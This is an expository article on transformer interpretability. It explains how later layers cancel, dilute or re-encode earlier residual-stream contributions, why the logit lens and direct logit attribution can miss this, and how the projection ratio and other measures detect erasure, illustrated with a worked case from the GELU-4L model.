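# Do Later Transformer Layers Cancel Early Ones, and Why Can Direct Readout Miss Early Computation?

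## The residual stream and what it means to read it directly

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then turns the final vector at each position into a score for every token that could come next. Each layer computes a new vector at each position and adds it to the one it received, rather than replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its final value is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers added.

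Researchers who study how trained networks produce their outputs rely heavily on this structure. Because the scores come from a sum, they can ask how much each term contributed. And because the partial sum after layer 10 has as many entries as the final one, they can multiply it by the model's output matrix early and see which tokens score highest. Both methods can mislead. Later layers may subtract what earlier ones added, so that a term that looks important has little to do with the final answer. Or an early layer may write a vector that matters only to other layers, and the output matrix turns it into noise.

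### What the layers read and write

In the largest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the stream at each token position is a vector of 1,600 numbers, the stack has 48 layers, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Each layer has two parts: a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularized the view of the stream as a channel through which these parts communicate. At any one position, the stream after the last layer $L$ is

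$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a^{\ell,h} + m^{\ell}\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, the vector that stands for the token itself, $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Each $a$ and each $m$ is a contribution.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head "reads" the stream by multiplying it by three learned matrices. This gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the position that will receive information, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position that might supply it. A softmax function turns the dot products of the query with the keys into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern $A_{ij}$. The head then uses these weights to mix the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$. The queries and keys therefore determine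 where the information comes from, and the values determine what information is moved. An earlier contribution to the stream can influence a later head through the head's query, key or value, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Queries, keys and values often have only 64 or 128 entries, so one head reads from and writes to a small part of the space.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get the activations of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Each neuron has an input direction, which it detects, and an output direction, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. In recent models such as Llama and Gemma, each neuron has two input directions, a "gate" and a "linear input", and multiplies the two readings, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in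 *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

Before every reading, the model normalizes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives the usual arrangement as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$, where $F_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ computes. The normalization acts on the copy that the layer reads, and the stream itself keeps its length. The most common form in older models is LayerNorm:

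$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean. After the last layer the model normalizes once more and applies the unembedding $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary token: $\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_L)$. Everything in this last step is linear up to a constant except the division by $\sigma$. That division depends on the whole stream, so each contribution slightly changes how much all the others count.

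Some recent models do not use the plain sum. In a design called Attention Residuals, each layer reads a mixture of earlier outputs with learned weights, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) contrasts with the fixed sum of a standard stream. A layer can then reduce the influence of old content by giving it a low weight, whereas a layer in a standard model would have to subtract it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a language model that applies this design to groups of four transformer layers. Outputs add up as usual within each group, and later layers weight the groups. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes both Attention Residuals and Hyper-Connections, which split the stream into several parallel ones.

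### Two ways of decoding early

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method treats an intermediate stream as though it were the final one:

$$\text{LogitLens}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_f(x_\ell)$$

where $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the model's final normalization. Descriptions vary in small ways. *MicroLens* (2026) includes the final normalization, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the formula without it, and the original post normalized but left out the learned rescaling. On GPT-2 the results often made sense. Given the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor" as the continuation before the model settled on the correct "oregressive".

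Applying the output matrix to intermediate layers was not guaranteed to work. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. It would lose no information, but the output matrix would produce nonsense at every layer except the last. Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 is unlikely to behave this way because residual connections let a layer leave most of the stream unchanged, and the penalty on large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones. Nostalgebraist still warned that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

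Direct logit attribution (DLA) applies the same decoding to one contribution $c$ instead of the whole stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)$$

where "cached" means that $\sigma$ keeps the value it had in the full run. With $\sigma$ fixed, the final logits are exactly the sum of the DLA values of the embedding and all the contributions, plus a constant. The two readouts are also close relatives: if both use the same $\sigma$, the logit lens at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the DLA values of everything written up to that point. They answer different questions, though. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the difference, the lens locates the layer where an answer becomes visible, while DLA identifies the components that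 write it.

### Direct and indirect effects

A contribution can change the output along two routes. Its vector stays in the sum and meets the unembedding at the end, and on the way up every later layer can read it and write something different because of it. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates the routes for a head output $a$, leaving normalization aside:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\big(a + R(a)\big) = \underbrace{W_U a}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{W_U R(a)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

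$R(a)$ stands for all the computation that follows. Much of it would have happened without $a$, so the part due to $a$ is the difference between runs with and without it, $W_U\,(R(a) - R(0))$. Direct readout computes only the first term, $W_U\,a$. Computing the difference requires running the later layers.

For some components, the second term accounts for nearly all of their effect. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a head in the first layer copies information about the preceding token into the present position. Heads in the second layer use that information in their keys to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that came after it, and raise that token's score. The mechanism depends on the first head, but that head contributes by steering attention in the second layer, which a list of tokens decoded from its output would not reveal.

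Normalization makes the routes harder to separate. Baroni and colleagues computed the exact direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and rerunning the final normalization and unembedding. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, DLA's estimates were off by 49% of the effect's average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, the error fell to zero, so all of it comes from holding $\sigma$ fixed. They also studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, which push all logits by a similar amount and so favour no token. Replacing these neurons' activations with an average raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The neurons work by changing $\sigma$, which DLA holds fixed, so DLA misses their effect. Wendler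 justifies leaving normalization out by arguing that a first-order approximation describes it well. That may be so, but holding $\sigma$ fixed is a cruder approximation.

A further assumption is that a direction a component writes to the residual stream stays in place for the rest of the pass. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, call this continuity of the residual stream. The arithmetic of DLA does not need it. If an early head writes $c$ and a later head writes $-c$, DLA credits the early head with $W_U c$ and the later one with $-W_U c$, and the total is correct. But a reader who looks only at the early head will conclude that it pushed the output towards certain tokens, when the later head cancelled its vector before it reached the output. The logit lens has a similar problem, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks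 highest at layer 10 (*PatchLens*, 2026).

### The 2021 conjecture about deletion

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components remove earlier content. They reasoned that information added to part of the stream persists until another layer actively deletes it, so the stream's dimensions act like memory or bandwidth. Demand for that bandwidth should be very high, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are therefore about 100 neurons per dimension in the layers below and another 100 in the layers above, and everything the lower layers pass up has to fit through one vector per token. They wrote that, perhaps for this reason, some neurons and heads seem to do "memory management" by reading in old content and writing out its negative.

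Their evidence is two sentences long. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity, a measure that runs from 1 for vectors in the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. Such a neuron detects a direction and then adds its reverse. Some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in the product $W_O W_V$. A head that attends only to its own position writes $W_O W_V x_i$, so for a direction with eigenvalue −0.8, it writes −0.8 units for every unit it reads.

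This evidence is only suggestive. Weights show what a component would do given the right input, but not how often that input occurs. Elhage and colleagues also note that the same weights might delete information only in some cases. Removing a guess that the context has ruled out, for example, would be part of working out the answer and would have little to do with freeing space. The bandwidth argument is also weaker than it looks, because a model can cope with the shortage through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues mention this in the same passage. They also found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, leaving the rest free for other uses.

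Gerstner and Schütze later studied neurons more systematically, comparing their input and output weights in 12 models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The median cosine between the two was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones, so reinforcement dominates first and removal becomes more common towards the end. In GPT-2, however, the neurons that oppose their own input are mostly in the earlier layers. The comparison uses only weights. Gerstner and Schütze left ablation experiments, which switch neurons off and could test what they do, for future work.

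### Cancellation, dilution, re-encoding, and content never meant for the output

A late readout can miss early content for largely unrelated reasons. Suppose the stream has three entries and the unembedding of the token "Paris" is (1, 0, 0). An early head writes (4, 0, 0) and the rest of the stream is (0, 3, 0), so the sum is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by the length, as a stand-in for normalization, gives "Paris" a score of 0.8.

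Suppose a later component adds (−3, 0, 0). Only a quarter of the head's vector is left in the sum, and the score falls to about 0.3. This is cancellation, and it counts as erasure if the later component wrote its vector because it had read the head's output. Showing that dependence requires an intervention as well as a measurement of direction.

Now suppose that later layers add (0, 37, 0) instead. The head's 4 units are still there, but the stream has grown to a length of about 40 and the score drops to 0.1. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces the name "dilution" for this effect to the team behind the Kimi models, who proposed Attention Residuals as a remedy. Dilution can happen without any layer opposing another. The squared length of $x + u$ is $\|x\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot u + \|u\|^2$, so even an update at right angles to the stream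 lengthens it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) bases its case against the plain sum on this. The 2023 post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, which compounds to roughly a factor of eight over 48 layers, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. The 2023 post favours the explanation that LayerNorm makes it hard to cancel an existing feature and easy to drown it out with larger new ones. A layer that receives only the normalized stream does not get the absolute size of what it would have to subtract. If this explanation is right, much early content may fade without any layer removing it, which bears directly on the deletion conjecture.

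Re-encoding moves information to a different direction. A later component adds (−4, 0, 4), and the stream becomes (0, 3, 4). The score for "Paris" is now zero, so a measurement along the old direction would show complete cancellation, but all the information is still in the third entry, where a later layer can read it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) claims that the logit lens fails in the middle of the stack because content there lies in a rotated frame, and that this happens because the stream has no privileged basis. The second claim does not follow. Having no privileged basis means that the stream could be rotated together with every matrix that touches it, including the unembedding, and such a rotation would leave the logit lens exactly as good as before. Whether middle layers use different directions from the output has to be measured. Layers also cannot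 rotate a vector that is already in the sum, because they can only add to it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) accordingly describes the last few layers as writing the prediction onto the output axis, rather than older content rotating towards it.

Finally, the early head might have written (0, 0, 4) from the start. Nothing cancelled, diluted or moved its output, which had no component along "Paris" at any layer. This is similar to the previous-token head, whose output serves another head's keys. The stream is then (0, 3, 4), the same vector that re-encoding produced, so no readout of that state, with the unembedding or any other matrix, can distinguish the two histories. Distinguishing them requires following the head's own vector from the layer where it enters the sum.

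## How to measure whether a written direction is cancelled

To track what happens to a head's vector after it is written, researchers compare it at each later layer with the residual stream or with what other components have written. Four measures are in common use, and they capture different things, so the same event can look like removal on one and reinforcement on another.

### Four measures and one example

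Suppose the stream holds $(0, 0, 9)$ and an attention head writes $b = (3, 4, 0)$. The stream becomes $x = (3, 4, 9)$. The length of $b$ is 5, and the length of $x$ is about 10.3.

The first measure is the projection ratio, which Janiak and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

This is the fraction of $b$ present in $x$. In the example it is 25/25 = 1, so all of the head's output is in the stream. The ratio was 0 before the head wrote. It is useful to check this earlier value because the ratio includes everything along $b$, whichever component wrote it. If the stream had held (−3, −4, 9) beforehand, the head would have raised the ratio from −1 to 0, and someone who looked only at later layers would wrongly conclude that something had erased the head's output.

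If a later component adds (−2.4, −3.2, 0), the stream becomes (0.6, 0.8, 9) and the ratio falls to 0.2. This is cancellation, because four fifths of the head's vector has been removed. If the later component instead dilutes the vector by adding (0, 0, 90), the stream becomes (3, 4, 99). Its dot product with $b$ is still 25, so the ratio stays at 1, but the cosine between $b$ and the stream drops from 0.49 to 0.05 because the stream is now almost ten times as long.

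The two numbers differ only by a ratio of lengths:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, b) = \cos(x, b)\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|b\|}$$

Under pure dilution, the cosine falls by the same factor that the stream's length grows, so the projection onto $b$, which is the cosine times that length, does not change. The projection ratio therefore shows whether $b$ is still in the sum, while the cosine shows how much $b$ counts after the model divides the stream by its length, as it does before every later layer and before the unembedding.

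The projection ratio for a sum of vectors is the sum of their ratios, so computing it for each component can show which one removed $b$. The vector (−2.4, −3.2, 0) has a ratio of −0.8 onto $b$, which matches the 0.8 fall in the stream's ratio. Janiak and colleagues apply the measure first to the whole stream, to find outputs that disappear, and then to single components, to find what removed them. The order of the two vectors matters. Projecting $b$ onto the later vector gives −1.25, which is not a share of $b$. Janiak and colleagues describe their second step with the writing component's output as the first vector, but their results, which they read as the share of that output removed, make sense only if it is the second. They report medians and quartiles over many samples, which is sensible because $\|b\|^2$ is tiny on a token where the head writes almost nothing, and the ratio can then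 take almost any value.

The second measure is the cosine between two contributions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, treat everything that a layer's attention and MLP add at a token as one vector, compute the cosine for every pair of layers, and average over about 100,000 tokens. This shows which layers tend to write against which others, without anyone having to choose a suspect head beforehand. But a cosine ignores length. The vectors (−2.4, −3.2, 0) and (−0.03, −0.04, 0) both have a cosine of −1 with $b$, but the second removes only 1% of it. When the cosine is negative, the fraction removed is its absolute value multiplied by the later vector's length and divided by the earlier one's. Patrawala and colleagues find average cosines of about −0.2 for neighbouring layers in several model families. At that cosine, the later layer removes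 a fifth of the earlier contribution if both vectors have the same length, and two fifths if the later one is twice as long.

The third and fourth measures compare a contribution with the stream that it joins. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* computes both, for whole layers and separately for attention and MLPs. The cosine between a layer's contribution and the incoming stream indicates whether the layer works against what is already there (negative), strengthens it (positive) or adds something new (near zero), though not which earlier component's content it affects. The relative norm, $r = \|c\|/\|x\|$ for a contribution $c$, indicates how far the layer can change the stream's direction. Together the two determine how the stream's length changes. If $\theta$ is the angle between $c$ and $x$, then

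$$\frac{\|x + c\|^2}{\|x\|^2} = 1 + 2r\cos\theta + r^2$$

The stream's norm shrinks only if $\cos\theta$ is below $-r/2$. A layer whose update has a relative norm of 0.4 and a cosine of −0.1 opposes the existing content on balance, but still increases the stream's norm by about 4%. Layers may therefore be removing content even when the norm grows.

The table gives these values for the two cases above and for a third, in which one component removes four fifths of $b$ and also writes 40 units of something else.

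| | Adds (−2.4, −3.2, 0) | Adds (0, 0, 90) | Adds (−2.4, −3.2, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection ratio of the new stream onto $b$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cosine between the addition and $b$ | −1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Cosine between the addition and the stream it joins | −0.49 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Length of the addition relative to that stream | 0.39 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Cosine between $b$ and the new stream | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

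In the third case, the cosine with $b$ is weak enough to overlook, and the cosine with the stream is strongly positive, which is usually taken to mean that the component reinforces existing content. Only the projection ratio shows the removal. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* mentions the same weakness of the cosine, which also fails to show new features when a layer erases and writes at once. The projection ratio is therefore the best of the four measures for a specific question about a known head's output, while the cosines are better suited to a first survey of a whole model.

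### How far growth alone dilutes an early contribution

At 4.5% per layer, GPT-2 XL's stream grows roughly eightfold. If no layer opposes or reinforces a vector that the first layer wrote, its projection ratio stays at 1, but its size relative to the stream falls to 12% of what it was. A cosine of 0.49 would become 0.06. This relative size halves about every 16 layers. Direct logit attribution shrinks by the same factor because it divides by the length of the final stream. However, the growth rate was roughly constant only from layer 5 to layer 41, and the growth factor over those 36 steps is 4.9.

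How much each layer writes can't be inferred from the growth rate alone. By the formula above, to lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer must add a vector 4.5% as long as the stream if it writes parallel to it, but 30% as long if it writes at right angles.

The shape of the growth curve depends on the same two quantities. If every block writes a vector of the same typical size and the vectors are unrelated, their squared lengths add. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives this kind of growth for models that normalize before each block, where the stream's variance rises in proportion to the number of layers and its length rises with the square root of that number. If the vectors all point the same way, their lengths add, so the stream's length grows linearly. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes linear growth early in training, when the layers' outputs still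 point roughly along the token's embedding. Exponential growth requires each layer to write a vector whose length is proportional to that of the stream it receives. Normalization removes the stream's length from the layer's input, so later layers need larger weights or some equivalent to do this. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper limit on the size of the final stream that is exponential in depth and depends on how strongly training penalizes large weights, which allows exponential growth but does not show that it occurs.

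These curves differ more in the sizes of individual layers' contributions than in the total. Forty-eight unrelated vectors of equal length add up to a vector about seven times as long as each one, close to the factor of eight in GPT-2 XL. But if contributions grow by 4.5% a layer, the last is eight times as large as the first instead of the same size, and what an early layer writes is smaller than what every later layer adds.

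Work since 2023 has found that the stream also grows in newer models, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measures average growth factors per layer of 1.111 in GPT-2 Small, 1.077 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the layers analyzed, the total growth was 4.3-fold, 1.5-fold and 4.4-fold. These rates should not be extended to whole models, because compounding the Qwen3 rate over all 36 layers would imply more than 25,000-fold growth. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the stream's average length grows 3.1-fold in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in a Llama model across the five layers studied in each. That analysis deliberately stops before the final layers, where the stream is expected to align with the answer token's output direction. *LayerRoPE* describes growth of "several orders of magnitude" between the embedding and the last layers as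 typical of current models. Dilution therefore also affects newer models, but its size has to be measured for each model and each range of layers. Over the range analyzed in Gemma-2-2B, an early contribution that later layers left untouched would lose only a third of its share.

Even as the stream grows, layers can differ in how much they dilute earlier content. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* finds that the stream grows faster than the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Their norm relative to the stream is steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. Since a layer with relative norm $r$ can lengthen the stream by a factor of at most $1 + r$, most layers in the second half can dilute older content only slowly and have little power to turn the stream in a new direction. In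 contrast, the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3 have steadier relative norms, and in the 32B version the early layers contribute less, relative to the stream, than the late ones. A training study, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), finds an imbalance similar to Llama's in models of 16 and 32 layers, where the variance of the stream accumulates with depth while the variance of the attention and MLP outputs grows only moderately.

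*LayerRoPE* reports that the learned weights that rescale the normalized stream grow with depth across 16 pretrained language models, especially those in front of the MLPs. In a detailed analysis of LLaMA-2 7B, about 99% of these weights follow a common upward trend. Larger weights amplify what a layer reads, but a gain that multiplies nearly all entries alike does not undo dilution, because it leaves the proportions of early and late content unchanged. A later layer can still pick out a diluted vector if its weights are sensitive to that direction and little else lies along it. Perhaps for this reason, dilution does not seem harmful in itself. At 1.3 billion parameters, the *LayerRoPE* design makes the variance of the stream 4 to 100 times larger than in the ordinary model, yet it reaches the ordinary model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation.

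*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) proposes separating removal from dilution by using two streams. Layers can erase content from the first, so that it is not "merely buried under later writes", but can only append to the second. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only the second. In the standard design, removal and dilution happen in the same vector, so the projection ratio is needed to tell them apart.

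### What counts as a large negative cosine

A cosine of −0.1, though close to a right angle, can be far below what chance would produce in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random vectors points along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. At $d = 4096$, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation is about 0.016, which puts −0.1 more than six standard deviations below zero.

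This comparison is too lenient, because real contributions do not point in random directions. Patrawala and colleagues find that in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they examine most closely, 500 to 800 of the 4,096 directions account for 80% of the variation in what a layer writes. Vectors confined to fewer directions have larger cosines by chance, both positive and negative. A layer may also write much the same vector on every token. Suppose one layer writes a fixed vector of length 1 plus a vector of length 2 that varies with the token. The next layer writes the opposite fixed vector plus an unrelated varying vector, also of length 2. If the varying vectors are at right angles to each other and to the fixed vectors, the cosine between the two layers' contributions is −1/(1 + 4) = −0.2 on every token. The layers cancel each other's fixed vectors, but the second does not respond to what the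 first wrote about a particular token.

Patrawala and colleagues use a stricter null model, which pairs one layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's contribution on a different token. Each layer keeps its average vector and preferred directions, but the two vectors no longer come from the same computation. In the example with the opposite fixed vectors, the mismatched pairs would also average −0.2, so the comparison would show no effect. For layers 4 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the mismatched pairs have a mean cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. That spread is twice what random vectors would give in the model's full space, and about what they would give in 940 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore three standard deviations from the mean, compared with six under the random-vector null.

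The mean is the more informative of the two figures. It is almost zero, so constant vectors of opposite sign cannot account for the average of −0.2 on matching tokens. However, the mean pools 16 pairs of layers, so the effects of constant vectors would partly cancel if the vectors opposed each other in some pairs and agreed in others.

Counting standard deviations helps to judge a single pair of vectors but is of little use for judging an average. With 100,000 independent tokens and a standard deviation of 0.033, the standard error of the average is only 0.0001. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true error is larger, but even an average of −0.01 might be statistically significant when the later contribution removes almost none of the earlier one. The share removed is therefore a better measure of the size of an average effect.

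Even a result that beats the stricter null model does not show that the later layer reacts to the earlier one, because both layers read nearly the same stream on a given token and might both be responding to something older in it. Patrawala and colleagues note this and use interventions to look for direct dependence. A negative cosine also does not show why a layer writes against the one before it. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) argues that in models with gated neurons, the next MLP writes against most contributions, so the cosine is weak evidence that the opposition is specific to the features the earlier layer wrote.

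### Shared directions, odd tokens and mixed signs

The shared-vector problem is worse for the stream itself than for contributions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream's states before and after a layer have a cosine close to 1, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* attributes to the known tendency of transformer states to cluster in a narrow range of directions. Much of this similarity may follow from arithmetic alone, since an update at right angles that lengthens the stream by 4.5% leaves a cosine of 0.96 between the old state and the new one. High similarity between successive states is therefore no evidence that a layer preserved earlier content. In the first example above, the cosine between the stream before and after the removal is 0.92, although most of $b$ has been removed.

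Removing the dominant shared direction can change a conclusion. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports an anomaly in Gemma-3 models under its default way of pooling tokens. The paper's controls include rescaling tokens to equal length and removing the top principal component, the direction along which the states vary most. In two larger versions of the model, every control brought the value below the reference level.

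The first token in a text needs separate treatment because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Its stream always starts from the same state, and later layers can learn exactly what it will contain. The 2023 analysis of GPT-2 XL left this position out of its averages because its norm follows a quite different curve. In the counts by Patrawala and colleagues, Llama's beginning-of-text token has no adjacent-layer cosines below −0.1, while ordinary tokens have around ten. Some positions also hold extremely large values; *LayerRoPE* cites earlier work on activations more than 3,000 times the mean. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a norm 1,000 times that of the others would double the average. The norm at the first position also depends on architecture, and a spike appeared there when *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* removed the normalization after each block from a Gemma-style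 model.

Superposition causes a different error, because a component that removes one feature will also seem to remove part of any feature that overlaps with it. In the running example, suppose another feature has the direction (1, 0, 0) and a later component subtracts 5 units of it. The stream becomes (−2, 4, 9), and the ratio onto $b$ falls from 1 to 0.4, even though the component may not have been responding to the head's output. The overlap in this example is large, with a cosine of 0.6. Overlaps between individual features in a real model may be much smaller, but there are many more of them. One way to distinguish this error from actual cancellation is to remove the head's output from the later component's input and check whether the component still writes the same vector.

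Averages can hide effects of opposite sign. If a layer opposes the previous one on half the tokens (cosine −0.3) and reinforces it on the other half (+0.3), the average cosine is zero, as it would be for unrelated layers. Across layers and tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines between neighbouring layers form two clusters, one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. A histogram over tokens and layers shows this kind of mixing. A layer may also reverse some directions and strengthen others within a single token, and the cosine measures only the net effect. Detecting this requires splitting the contribution into directions and computing the projection ratio along each.

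## Following a written direction until it is removed

The small language model GELU-4L provides a worked example of erasure. It has four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, offers it online as a toy model. Janiak and colleagues searched it for what they call clean-up behaviour, in which an early component writes a direction, later components use it, another component writes its negative, and the direction then serves some other purpose. They looked for a component whose output disappears, identified the components that remove it, tested whether the removal depends on that output, and computed direct logit attribution (DLA) for the writing and removing components. They number layers and heads from zero, so L0H2 is the third head of the first layer.

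### Finding the writer and its erasers

Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 samples of its training text, each 1,024 tokens long. For every head and MLP, they used the projection ratio to track how much of its output remained in the stream at later points. The output of L0H2 consistently disappeared. Before the head writes, the stream holds almost nothing along the direction of its output, so the ratio is near 0. The ratio then rises to about 1, deviating slightly because other heads in the same layer also write a little along that direction. It stays near 1 through the rest of layer 0 and all of layer 1, then falls almost to 0 once the attention heads of layer 2 have written. These figures are medians over about 300,000 token positions. The size of the fall varies, and Janiak and colleagues believe it depends more on a token's position than on the text.

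To find the cause, they projected the output of every other component onto that of L0H2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios. The median of their sum was −0.907, so together these heads remove 90.7% of what L0H2 wrote, or about 15% each on average. An earlier version of the paper gives 90.3%.

### Cutting the path between them

Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads respond to L0H2, since the negative ratios alone do not show this. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the layer-2 heads use to compute their values. They did not change the queries and keys, so the heads attended to the same positions as before, and every other component still received the original stream.

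With the path cut, a median of 0.91 of L0H2's output remained in the stream after the attention heads of layer 2, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. If the ratio was 1 beforehand, it fell by 0.88 in the normal run and by 0.09 with the path cut. About nine tenths of the removal therefore depends on the heads reading L0H2's output through their values, which makes it erasure and not just cancellation.

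A head can erase a vector at its own position only if the values it collects contain something similar. This is true of a head that attends to its own position, which is the kind Elhage and colleagues had in mind in 2021. It can also be true of a head that attends elsewhere, if the vector is much the same at neighbouring positions. L0H2 may be an example. Janiak and colleagues say its function is not totally clear, but that it resembles heads that supply information about a token's position in the text.

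### Why direct logit attribution gives a false positive

Janiak and colleagues then found the model's two top-ranked tokens at each of about 30,000 positions in 30 text samples. They used DLA to compute how much L0H2 and the six erasing heads raised the first token's logit relative to the second's. The correlation between L0H2's effect and the erasers' combined effect was only about −0.16. This is unsurprising if the erasers also do other work, since much of their output would then be unrelated to L0H2.

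They therefore isolated the part of each eraser's output that comes from L0H2. If $h_j$ is L0H2's output at position $j$ after normalization, and $A^c_{ij}$ is the attention that eraser $c$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$, this part is

$$\sum_j A^c_{ij}\, W_O^c W_V^c\, h_j$$

The DLA of this part, summed over the six heads, has a correlation of −0.702 with the DLA of L0H2, and the fitted line has a slope of −0.613. Complete erasure would give −1 for both. The slope means that the erasers' response cancels, on average, about 0.6 of every logit that DLA attributes to L0H2. The correlation implies that L0H2's DLA accounts for only about half of the variation in the response.

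The slope suggests weaker erasure than the 90.7% found with the projection ratio. The two figures can differ because the projection ratio measures what happens along L0H2's own vector, while DLA measures the direction that separates two particular tokens, and the erasers can write along that direction for other reasons. The 90.7% also includes the small part that the heads write even when they cannot read L0H2's output. The slope is more relevant to the model's predictions, and by that measure almost two fifths of the apparent effect remains.

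To show how this can mislead, Janiak and colleagues chose four tokens and wrote a prompt for each that made the model rank it first. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than the logit for "top". After a sentence ending in "the Seventh-day Adventist", the logit for "Church" was 0.94 higher than the logit for "church". In the other two prompts, the model's top prediction was "State" after "I went to university at Michigan" and a double underscore in a piece of Python code. According to DLA, L0H2 contributed significantly to the model's answer in all four cases.

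They then replaced the head's input with the corresponding input from unrelated texts of the same length. Over 300 such texts, the DLA values of L0H2 stayed the same. The same replacement strongly changed the values of four other heads, which they had chosen for having the highest DLA on the respective prompts. At that position, L0H2 evidently writes a vector that favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about, rather than responding to the cupboard or the church.

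DLA's total is still correct because the erasers' scores offset L0H2's, but L0H2's score alone is a false positive. If L0H2 had written nothing, the erasers would not have written most of their opposing vector either. At the average slope, a head with a DLA score of one logit makes a net difference of about 0.4 logits once the response of the six erasers is included.

The replacement test would not establish this without the evidence of erasure. A head that favours "bottom" at a certain position in every text may still raise the score of "bottom", just as a constant added to the logits would. Janiak and colleagues measured the replacement's effect on the head's DLA, but not its effect on the model's predictions, which would have been the more direct test. They also chose the prompts to produce the error, so the four cases show that it can happen, but not how often.

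### One head in one small model

Janiak and colleagues found L0H2 by scanning the model for outputs that disappear, so this example is weak evidence of how common erasure is. The ratios show that the head's output persists for a while and then disappears, but not which components use it in the meantime. Janiak and colleagues deferred the question of what happens to the direction once it is free. The 2021 conjecture attributed deletion to a shortage of space in the stream. Testing that explanation would require evidence that later components reuse the direction, or that the model predicts worse when the erasure fails.

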